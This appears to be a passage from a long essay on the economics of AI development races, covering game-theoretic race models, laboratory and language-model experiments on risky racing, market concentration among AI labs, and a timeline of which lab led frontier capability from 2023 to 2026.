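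Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that a larger catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

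leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I,

follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D.

Suppose V is 30, π is 0.8, D is 200, I is 8 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 24, but the follower expects to lose 40, so each would rather lead. The catastrophe costs both of them 40 on average, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)·π],

which doesn't contain D. With S at zero, the players deploy once V reaches 10, although the leader doesn't expect to gain until V reaches 60. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region".

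| Follower's share, S | Value at which players deploy | Value at which the leader expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 25% | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 50 | 100 |
| 45% | 100 | 109 |

Tan assumes that S, the follower's share of the value, is close to zero because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the players would wait to deploy until AGI was worth twice as much. This threshold rises without limit as S approaches one half, and the region disappears when S reaches about 45.5 percent. The catastrophe still cancels out at every share below one half, but the rush to deploy depends on how little the follower gets. Tan therefore proposes agreements to share the winnings and a financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system.

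The result also depends on comparing only leading with following. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 24 or 40. Tan defends leaving this option out by arguing that once a race is under way, each side should expect its rival to press ahead, which amounts to assuming no trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can end the danger by stopping if its rival will stop too, so a higher hazard brings both the floor and the ceiling closer.

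Tan also considers players who believe they are safer than their rivals. A player that thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 77 percent chance will deploy at a value of 2.5 instead of 10. The worse such a player expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it deploys. This is an uncomfortable result for any lab that says it must stay at the frontier for the sake of safety.

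### Who is ahead when the race slows

*Racing to Ruin* is mainly about the pace of the race and says little about concentration. Neither firm can get ahead while both are running, because they start level and move at the same speed. A gap opens only if one stops first, and it is permanent because stopping is irreversible. In the market-share example with γ above about 1.8, Fudenberg and Koh compute an equilibrium in which one firm stops early and the other goes further, but nothing about the firms determines which one stops early. Tan's model doesn't predict concentration either, because Tan assumes that the winner takes everything.

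In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead stays the same size if both firms race. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader slows down while the follower runs at full speed until it draws level. The leader will give up its lead this way only if safety research isn't too far behind. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up isn't worthwhile, and the leader races on. A lab that is ahead therefore has more to lose from a slowdown than its rivals do, even if it also fears a catastrophe.

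The lead from secret racing is permanent only because the model leaves out copying. If followers closed 13 percent of the gap each month, as in Gan's example, half of that lead would be gone about five months after the rival started to race. Copying would then make cheating less rewarding, so firms could sustain restraint with longer delays than the table shows.

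## How people and language models play staged races

In these models, each lab can work out the value of every position in the race. People rarely can, so economists have paid volunteers to play simplified races and compared their choices with the equilibrium.

### Patent races in the laboratory

In an early test published in 2002, the economist Daniel Zizzo had volunteers play the staged race of Harris and Vickers, in which progress depends partly on luck. In theory, the leader should invest more than the follower, and a wide gap should leave the leader almost alone in the race. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a wide gap didn't leave them almost alone. Tied players did invest more near the end, as predicted, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so the approaching finish may not be the reason.

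*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested races with luck, several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the set-up can decide whether the rivals keep competing or one of them takes a lasting lead. The volunteers who played these races reacted much less to such changes, and in most versions one player ended up with a lasting lead. In a 2008 working paper, Breitmoser and colleagues also reported that investment was highest when the rivals were close. They could explain this by assuming that players usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially ones that barely reduce their payoff. They did not need to assume that people enjoy beating a close rival.

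*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) removed luck from the race. Its 94 volunteers played 470 two-person races to a target of 16 points. In each round, a player could stand still, walk (1 point for 0.2 units of money) or run (2 points for 0.8 units). If both players moved, each got an extra point. Both could see everything, and the first to reach the target won 20 units. In theory, players who are level should both run, but a player two or more points behind should quit and let the leader walk to the finish.

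| Gap between the players | Follower stands still | Follower runs | Leader runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% |
| Theory, for all three gaps | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Followers did give up, but much later than they should have. They stood still nearly all the time only when they were five or more points behind. Players who started ahead still won about 95 percent of the time. In long races that began with a two-point gap, the pair wasted 20 percent of the money they could have earned together, although the theory predicts no waste. The discouragement effect was weaker than predicted, which made the race faster and more expensive but rarely changed the winner.

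Kassab and Xie found the predicted order of effort: tied players worked hardest, and leaders worked harder than followers. Zizzo found no difference in effort between leaders and close followers. The results may differ because of how certain progress was in each race, since a follower who can't catch up by luck has less reason to continue. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

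Kassab and Xie also describe two related experiments. In one, by Aghion and others (2018), fiercer competition made level players invest more and laggards invest less, as the theory of escaping competition predicts. In the other, by Silipo (2005), players could do their research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish.

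### A race in which carelessness saves time

None of these games lets a player gain speed by taking risks. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams can do this in every round. A safe team needs W rounds to win a prize B. An unsafe team works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Teams copy others who earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium, so profitable strategies spread.

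When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, a team's average payoff per round, as a multiple of B/W, is roughly:

| Team's choice | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two teams earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe when 1/2 exceeds s(1 − p)/2, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

But safety spreads only if it earns more on average when half of the rivals are safe and half are unsafe. This requires 1/2 to exceed 3s(1 − p)/2, or

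p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose carelessness makes a team 50 percent faster. If the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, the teams do better when all are careless, and carelessness spreads. If the risk is above 78 percent, they do better when all are safe, and safety spreads without help. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would still do better if all were safe, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that safety rules help only there. With more teams, at least one is more likely to be careless and win, so the dilemma zone grows and the range where safety spreads by itself disappears.

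In a very long race, income from each round matters more than the final prize. Safe strategies then spread more easily, sometimes even when the teams would earn more by taking risks.

The conclusion about safety rules depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racing teams earn. They get similar results for a short race when a setback also hurts the other teams, but they leave out harm to everyone else. If an AI accident could hurt the public, a risk that benefits the labs might still be bad for society.

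### The same game for people and language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in a race based on this model. The human data come from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026).

Two players each run a company. In every round, they choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes them one and a half steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward has a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ends, the player who has gone further wins 100 units, or each gets 50 if they are tied. Players also earn a small amount each round, and an unsafe move always earns 1.4 units more than a safe one.

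At the end of a race, a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Both players know the maximum, which stays fixed throughout a race. A loser faces no such risk and keeps its earnings from the rounds.

These rules make a tiny lead extremely valuable. In Gan's terms, contest sensitivity is at its maximum. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe get 59 units each. If one of them makes one unsafe move, that player wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff rises to 99 units.

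The rules also push laggards toward unsafe moves. A player with no hope of winning earns more by playing unsafe and risks nothing, because only winners suffer setbacks. A laggard who plays unsafe may therefore simply be calculating payoffs rather than acting out of fear of falling behind. The game also can't test the discouragement effect, because players can't slow down further or quit.

### What people did

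Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 finished. After the first round, participants chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices.

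A player who had just played safe was more likely to switch to unsafe play if the opponent had played unsafe. The odds of switching rose by about 80 percent in the main analysis. In an analysis that allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, they rose by only a third, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The paper's title refers to a weaker result. After both players had played safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about 26 percent, an effect that was barely statistically significant. But the paper's estimates imply that after a player's own unsafe move, each step of lead raised the odds of another by roughly 20 percent. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that players who are behind generally take more risks.

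### What the language models did

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly small, cheap versions. The table shows the share of unsafe moves for the five models with results at each risk level. The last row shows the prediction of an evolutionary model like Han's, in which successful strategies spread.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
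|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe moves 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. Opus came closest to the sharp switch from unsafe to safe play that the theory predicts as risk rises, since it nearly always made unsafe moves at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

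Players with similar averages can behave differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its games matched none of the patterns. The opponent's last move best predicted a person's next choice. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

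Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with more players, though adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

In these larger groups, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly changed with its position. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as strongly inclined to take risks, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal comes from the rules, because players who make more unsafe moves are more likely to be in the lead. Across the models they tested this way, changing the company's description from the most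 cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than a change of position did.

Pham and colleagues tested in detail how well a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. This model wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the same rules came with a different story. The stronger models may understand the game much better, but even good play would not make them substitutes for people. A researcher who used GPT-5.4-nano to simulate a race between human managers would get the right average, but the process behind it would differ from the managers' own.

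### From a two-pound prize to a company

The winner's prize was worth £2 in the online AI race and five Canadian dollars in Kassab and Xie's races, where running for one round cost 20 cents. A follower could keep going out of boredom or pride at almost no cost. A frontier lab has to find billions of dollars for another large programme, and its investors may refuse. Followers in these experiments therefore probably persist longer than lagging labs that are short of money would. Their behaviour may be a better guide to richer labs such as Google and Meta.

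The stakes matter even more for safety. A player could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds, and one player's setback never harmed the other, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model is shared. We therefore can't infer from the 56 percent rate of unsafe moves how careless labs will be, or even whether they would take more or fewer risks than the volunteers.

Short games create a different problem, which is that players can practice. Kassab and Xie's players came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of their sessions, after several races with new opponents. The head of a lab gets no practice races, so the volunteers' early mistakes may be more realistic than their later play. But a lab has months to think about each decision and can hire people to analyze it.

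The volunteers also decided alone, whereas a company has a board, staff who can resign and customers who can leave. Participants in the online race were about 28 on average, and nearly half were from South Africa. Nationality and age didn't clearly predict their choices, but comparing individuals can't show how an organization would behave.

I put more weight on comparisons within an experiment than on the rates themselves. Breitmoser and colleagues found the most investment when rivals were close, and so did Kassab and Xie, even though the first race involved luck and had no fixed end, while the second had a finish line and no luck. Their agreement makes it more plausible that frontier labs also race hardest when they are level, but not that they do so for the same reasons.

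### Races around a table

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, allows many moves that these experiments leave out. Players represent governments and technology companies, mostly in the United States and China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compiles the recollections of three organizers who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

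Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which the organizers call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Theft of models or secret methods was among the most common events. Companies usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Companies also tended to stress safety when talking to governments but neglect it internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and often involved deception.

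Such games are useful for revealing moves that a mathematical model leaves out. For example, the staged models don't let a laggard attack the leader, but players kept finding that option. A game can also show policymakers how quickly an agreement might break down.

The games are much weaker evidence about how likely these outcomes are. The designers decide how fast AI advances and how easily one team can steal from another, which helps determine whether the teams finish together. They also created the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risks, so players may have come expecting a crisis. The findings rest on what three organizers remembered from almost 200 hours of play, and dramatic games are easier to remember. Players acting as presidents or chief executives also don't face the real consequences of starting a war.

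## From the best model to market share

The volunteers in these experiments knew what the winner would earn, but a lab with the best model doesn't, because its earnings depend on how much customers will pay for the improvement and how easily they can buy from someone else. In November 2024 the leading models were nearly equal. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's best model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's when users compared their answers. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue. A lab can therefore dominate the market with only a small lead in capability, and it can also have the best model but few customers.

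### The case for a natural monopoly

A year earlier, the same two economists had described a market that looked much closer to monopoly. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and answering one more question costs little. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, by one estimate. To recover $100 million, a lab with 1 million customers would need $100 from each, while a lab with 10 million would need $10. The same model can also plan holidays and check code, so a company that already has one can enter a new line of business cheaply.

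Vipra and Korinek thought several other advantages would help whoever came first. Early entrants secure chips, data and researchers, and later ones pay more for them. A rich company can sell below cost until its competitors give up. It can also build its model into products people already use, as Google and Microsoft did with their office software. Vipra and Korinek considered network effects minor. They expected very few companies at the frontier and intense competition among makers of weaker models.

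By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described pricing as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. They still thought economies of scale could concentrate the market later, but high fixed costs don't prevent fierce competition as long as someone is willing to fund the losses.

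### Two labs, two training bills

Suppose two labs sell AI subscriptions to 100 million customers, who each want one subscription a year. A subscription is worth up to $500 to a customer and costs $50 to provide, and each lab spends $4 billion a year on training. If the labs' models are interchangeable, each lab gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $50. Neither lab then recovers any of its training costs, so at least one eventually has to stop training.

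Now suppose the models suit different people because one writes better code and the other better prose. Customers are spread evenly between those who value the first model $100 a year more than the second and those who value the second $100 a year more than the first. At equal prices, each lab has 50 million customers. A lab that cuts its price by $1 wins 500,000 more customers but earns $1 less from each of its original 50 million. The gain and loss are equal when the lab earns $100 per customer above the cost of service, so both labs charge $150. Each makes $5 billion before training costs and $1 billion after them.

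Each lab earns t·N/2 before training costs, where N is the number of customers and t is the most that any customer would lose by using the less suitable model. Two labs can survive only if this covers each lab's training costs. A lab without a rival can charge far more, so it can afford to spend much more on training.

| Most a customer loses with the less suitable model | Largest training bill that two labs can each afford | Largest training bill that one lab can afford |
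|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | $45 billion |
| $20 | $1 billion | $43 billion |
| $100 | $5 billion | $35 billion |
| $200 | $10 billion | $25 billion |

Interchangeable models are good for customers at first, but they make it hardest for a second lab to stay in the market. Near-equal models and falling prices are therefore weak evidence against an eventual monopoly.

The training bill can also turn a modest lead into a monopoly. In the $100 case, if one model becomes worth $60 a year more to everybody, the leader can raise its price and still get 60 percent of the customers. Before training costs, the leader then earns $7.2 billion a year and the follower earns $3.2 billion. Both can stay if training costs $3 billion a year, but at $4 billion the follower loses $0.8 billion a year, and if it quits, the leader gets the whole market. If customers cared only $20 about which model suited them,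 the same lead would give the leader the whole market immediately.

A lab that has already trained a model will sell it at any price above the cost of serving it. The lab decides whether to quit when the next training bill is due, and its investors may keep paying if they expect the rival to quit first. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) cites an estimate that frontier training runs have become about 2.4 times as expensive each year since 2016. At that rate, the $4 billion in the example becomes $9.6 billion a year later, and two labs would need 192 million customers instead of 80 million.

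Garicano and Saa-Requejo think this leaves labs in a trap. A lab that stops investing loses its lead, so it has to put its profits into the next model. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

Anthropic's finances show how thin the margin can be. It told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first, and its first operating profit, of about $559 million, or 5 percent of revenue. It expected to return to losses later in the year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that compute serves customers, so not all of the spending is a fixed cost like the training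 bill in the example.

### Market shares since 2023

The market for language models has become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about 2.2 companies of equal size to about 4.8.

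Visits to chatbot websites show the same direction but more concentration. Huxiu's *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (2026) (Winner takes all, or a hundred flowers?) gives these figures:

| Chatbot | Share of visits, May 2025 | Share of visits, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Claude | 1.6% | 8.9% |

ChatGPT lost almost a third of its share of visits in a year, but the top three still had 89 percent. By the same index, the market went from the equivalent of fewer than two equal-sized companies to fewer than three. Visits don't measure revenue, and they leave out most business use. Google can also promote Gemini to people who already use its search engine and email, so Gemini may have grown without having the better model.

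Businesses mostly buy access to models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this market using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. The most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

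In any month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of the others gave one model over 90 percent of their work. Firms therefore seem to have a favorite model, but not a permanent one. But the same pattern could appear without any old customers switching, if new customers start with the latest model. On OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet, which suggests some loyalty to the lab. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than most.

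### Falling prices and expensive frontier models

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models of 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper by late 2025. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly the same, because they moved to better models as these appeared. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* likewise finds that prices halved about every 13 months for cheap models and every 19 months for mid-range ones, but showed no clear trend for the most advanced. Competition has made old capabilities very cheap, but not new ones. This part of Vipra and Korinek's forecast has held up well, even though the frontier has more companies than they expected.

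Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open models limit what the leading labs can charge. They say a customer can switch by changing a setting, and that MiniMax's M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls the result a "commodity trap", in which open models push prices toward the cost of service while fixed costs stay enormous.

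The limit must be fairly high so far. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores but handled less than 30 percent of the tokens. Customers evidently pay for something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or support.

Chinese models have been seven months behind American models on average, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This gap could mean that customers pay heavily for the best model. It could also reflect lower prices in China, a shortage of chips or foreign customers' distrust of Chinese software, so it isn't a good measure of how much revenue a seven-month lead brings.

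### When users improve the model

Google beat Microsoft in web search partly because it had more users. It learned from their searches which results were useful, and the improved results attracted still more users. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will usually work for AI labs, because business customers keep their own data and their contracts often bar the labs from training on it. They do think it could work for coding.

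*The Task Frontier Race* (2026) gives a condition for such learning to tip a market toward one company. It is an unsigned theory paper with no estimates from data, so it can illustrate the mechanism but not its strength. In *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), the gap in appeal between two labs changes each period to

new gap = (1 − ρ)·gap + L·(leader's share − follower's share),

where ρ is the share of the gap that disappears through ordinary catching up, and L is how much a lab would gain by learning from the whole market. The leader's market share is 1/(1 + e^(−k·gap)), where k is the contest sensitivity. A tie is unstable if

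L > 2ρ/k.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and k is 1, so the threshold is 0.4. If L is 0.2, a lab with 62 percent of the market gradually falls back to 50. If L is 0.5, its share rises to about 86 percent, and if L is 0.8, to about 98 percent. A market can therefore tip toward the leader and still leave a substantial share for its rival.

The leader's growing market share may or may not lead to better AI. Records of corrected mistakes can help a lab's models handle tasks they couldn't before. If they don't, the leader only becomes harder to replace, which the paper calls "pure lock-in". User data should help most where a program or person can detect and correct a mistake, as in coding. It should help less in medicine, where mistakes may go unnoticed or privacy law may keep the records out of training.

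### Long tasks and irreversible mistakes

*The Task Frontier Race* also predicts where customers will pay for a slightly better model. It classifies tasks by how many dependent steps they have and by how well the person or system doing them can recover from an error. Suppose the leader's model gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time and the follower's 2 percent. The table shows how often each model completes a task, with and without one chance to correct each step.

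| Task | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, one retry per step | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 100 steps, one retry per step | 99% | 96% |
| 10 steps, no retries | 90% | 82% |
| 100 steps, no retries | 37% | 13% |

If completing the 100-step task is worth $100, the better model is worth about $23 more per attempt without retries but only about $3 more with them. A follower that is $10 cheaper therefore wins only the customers who can retry. The paper gives product recommendation as an example of short tasks that tolerate errors, and drug discovery and critical infrastructure as examples of long tasks with little room for error.

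The calculation assumes that the user notices every mistake and that a second attempt is independent of the first. A model that has misunderstood the problem may repeat its error, which would preserve more of the leader's advantage. By the paper's reasoning, cheap followers should do well in coding, because programmers can run tests and try again. But Demirer and colleagues found that programming customers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play went to much weaker ones. Repeated errors may explain this mismatch. A programmer's time may also cost so much more than tokens that avoiding a few retries pays for the better model.

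Learning from users can extend a leader's lead, but rivals can reduce it by copying. Tasks that tolerate mistakes give the leader the most useful data, but a cheap follower can also do them nearly as well. In tasks that don't tolerate mistakes, a small lead is worth more, but a large market share may do less to extend it.

### Control of chips and cloud computing

Concentration is much greater among the labs' suppliers. According to a July 2026 OECD report cited by Huxiu, the three largest cloud companies had about 74 percent of the world market in 2023, and Nvidia about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. The chip manufacturer TSMC is another bottleneck. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, AI chips took up 9 percent of its output from one advanced process in 2025 and are projected to take up 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in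 2027.

When chips are scarce, a lead in capability can become a larger lead in the market. If one lab earns $3 from an hour of computing and another earns $2, the first can offer $2.50 and get all the chips for sale. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid other labs because they earn more from compute. He adds that training has economies of scale. Chip companies may resist this concentration, because a supplier is safer with several strong customers. Vipra and Korinek noted that Nvidia gave a new cloud company, CoreWeave, preferential access to chips, which helped it compete with the largest cloud providers.

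Scarcity also weakens price competition. A lab without spare chips gains little by undercutting its rival, since it couldn't serve the new customers. Both labs can then charge more than what it costs to serve customers, even if their models are interchangeable. This leaves more room for a second lab than the example suggests. But the chip and cloud companies can raise their own prices and take much of that extra revenue.

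Cloud companies also own parts of the labs. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on a 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report to argue that such deals tie labs to the companies they might otherwise displace. These investments keep more labs in business, which makes the market for models look competitive, but they also give a few companies a share of the profits whichever lab succeeds. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that cloud companies can bear losses on their own AI products while earning money from every developer that rents their machines.

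### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, doesn't try to predict a single outcome. He asks how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The answers produce four scenarios:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Developers of applications |
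| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Companies with data and expertise in one field |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and the largest technology companies |

Chip and computing companies do well in all four. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the frontier labs' current valuations, because it would let a few of them earn large profits. High valuations therefore show that investors expect something like Big AI, but they make it more likely only by giving the labs more money to spend.

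Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) expects the industry to resemble cloud computing, with room for several companies that can sustain enormous investments. In the two-lab example, this requires models to differ enough, or chips to be scarce enough, to keep prices above the cost of service. If neither condition holds, Brent Crude AI could shrink to a single producer.

### Being first in a few areas

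Furman's view fits Specialized Frontiers best. He told Sweet that the very best model matters for cybersecurity, espionage and some cutting-edge research, but that the labs may be competing for "a smaller and smaller segment" of users who need it. Demirer and colleagues' data partly support him. The most capable models get 10 percent of tokens, and the rest go to models well below the best available. For many uses, a better model apparently isn't worth its higher price.

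But the segment doesn't have to shrink in value. Customers have kept spending about as much per token by moving to better models, and a model that can do longer tasks creates new demand. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington research organization CNAS, describes the share of the market that "good enough" AI will capture as very uncertain.

### What a bust could do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, fears that the market could become concentrated even if the labs' bets fail. In Brookings' *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that unless regulators act first, dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash like the one that hit the railroads. After the Panic of 1873, bankers reorganized failed railroads into ever larger systems. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American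 track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

A bust could even give the market to the lab with the worse model. Suppose the training bill in the earlier example rises to $8 billion. The lab with the better model now loses $0.8 billion a year, and the follower loses $4.8 billion. If the leader depends on outside investors and they stop paying, it fails. The follower can continue if it belongs to a company with a profitable search engine, and it could earn $27 billion a year once it is the only lab left.

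The comparison with railroads has limits. Track stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips and models become outdated within a few years, so a company that buys a failed lab gets a less durable asset than one that buys a failed railroad. Open models also remain available after their developer fails, and could help new companies enter the market. But a new company would still need a lot of money to develop its next model, at a time when investors would be least willing to provide it.

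### What prize to put in a race model

A single award at the end of the race fits a market in which something permanently shuts out the other labs. Self-improving AI or a bust might do that. The market data so far don't fit such an award, because the early leader has lost market share. They fit better with a model in which each lab's share of profits depends on the gap between the labs. In the two-lab example, where a customer's preference for one model over the other is worth up to $100, each $10 of extra value in the leader's model raises its market share by 1.7 percentage points, until the follower can no longer pay for training.

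Treating the whole market as one contest is still too simple if some customers need the best model and others don't. Suppose 70 percent of revenue comes from forgiving tasks, where a weaker model will do, and 30 percent from unforgiving tasks, where it won't. The contest sensitivity is 0.05 a month for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The table compares the leader's total share with its share in a single-prize contest, whose sensitivity of 0.13 was chosen so that the two shares match at a six-month lead.

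| Leader's lead | Leader's share, separate prizes | Leader's share, single prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 55% | 53% |
| 6 months | 69% | 69% |
| 1 year | 75% | 83% |
| 2 years | 84% | 96% |

With separate prizes, a lab gains more from the first month of a lead. It gains less from extending a long lead, because it has already won most of the customers who need the best model. Labs that are level therefore have a strong reason to race. A lab a year behind keeps a quarter of the revenue instead of a sixth, which should weaken the discouragement effect.

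The model should also subtract the costs of chips and the next round of training from each lab's revenue. A follower with a quarter of the market's revenue can stay in the race only if that share covers these costs or someone else will pay the difference.

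## The record of the frontier labs from 2023 to 2026

To compare race models with history, we need a measure of each lab's capability over the whole period. No single test is enough, because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the years since 2022 into eras, each with its own tests.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. It uses the results of models that have taken several tests to estimate how hard each test is, so it can compare models that have few tests in common. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

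### Who led and for how long

The table lists each change of leader. The first ten rows use Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, and the last two use scores from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Leader | Took the lead with | Date | Length of lead | Highest score during lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 352 days | 126.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 40 days | 126.5 |
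| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 72 days | 128.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 84 days | 130.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 200 days | 142.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 16 days | 144.6 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 216 days | 150.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 23 days | 153.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 180 days | 161.7 |
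| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | At least 12 weeks | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September or October 2026 | 2 to 10 weeks | 169 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | About a week, then a tie | 174 |

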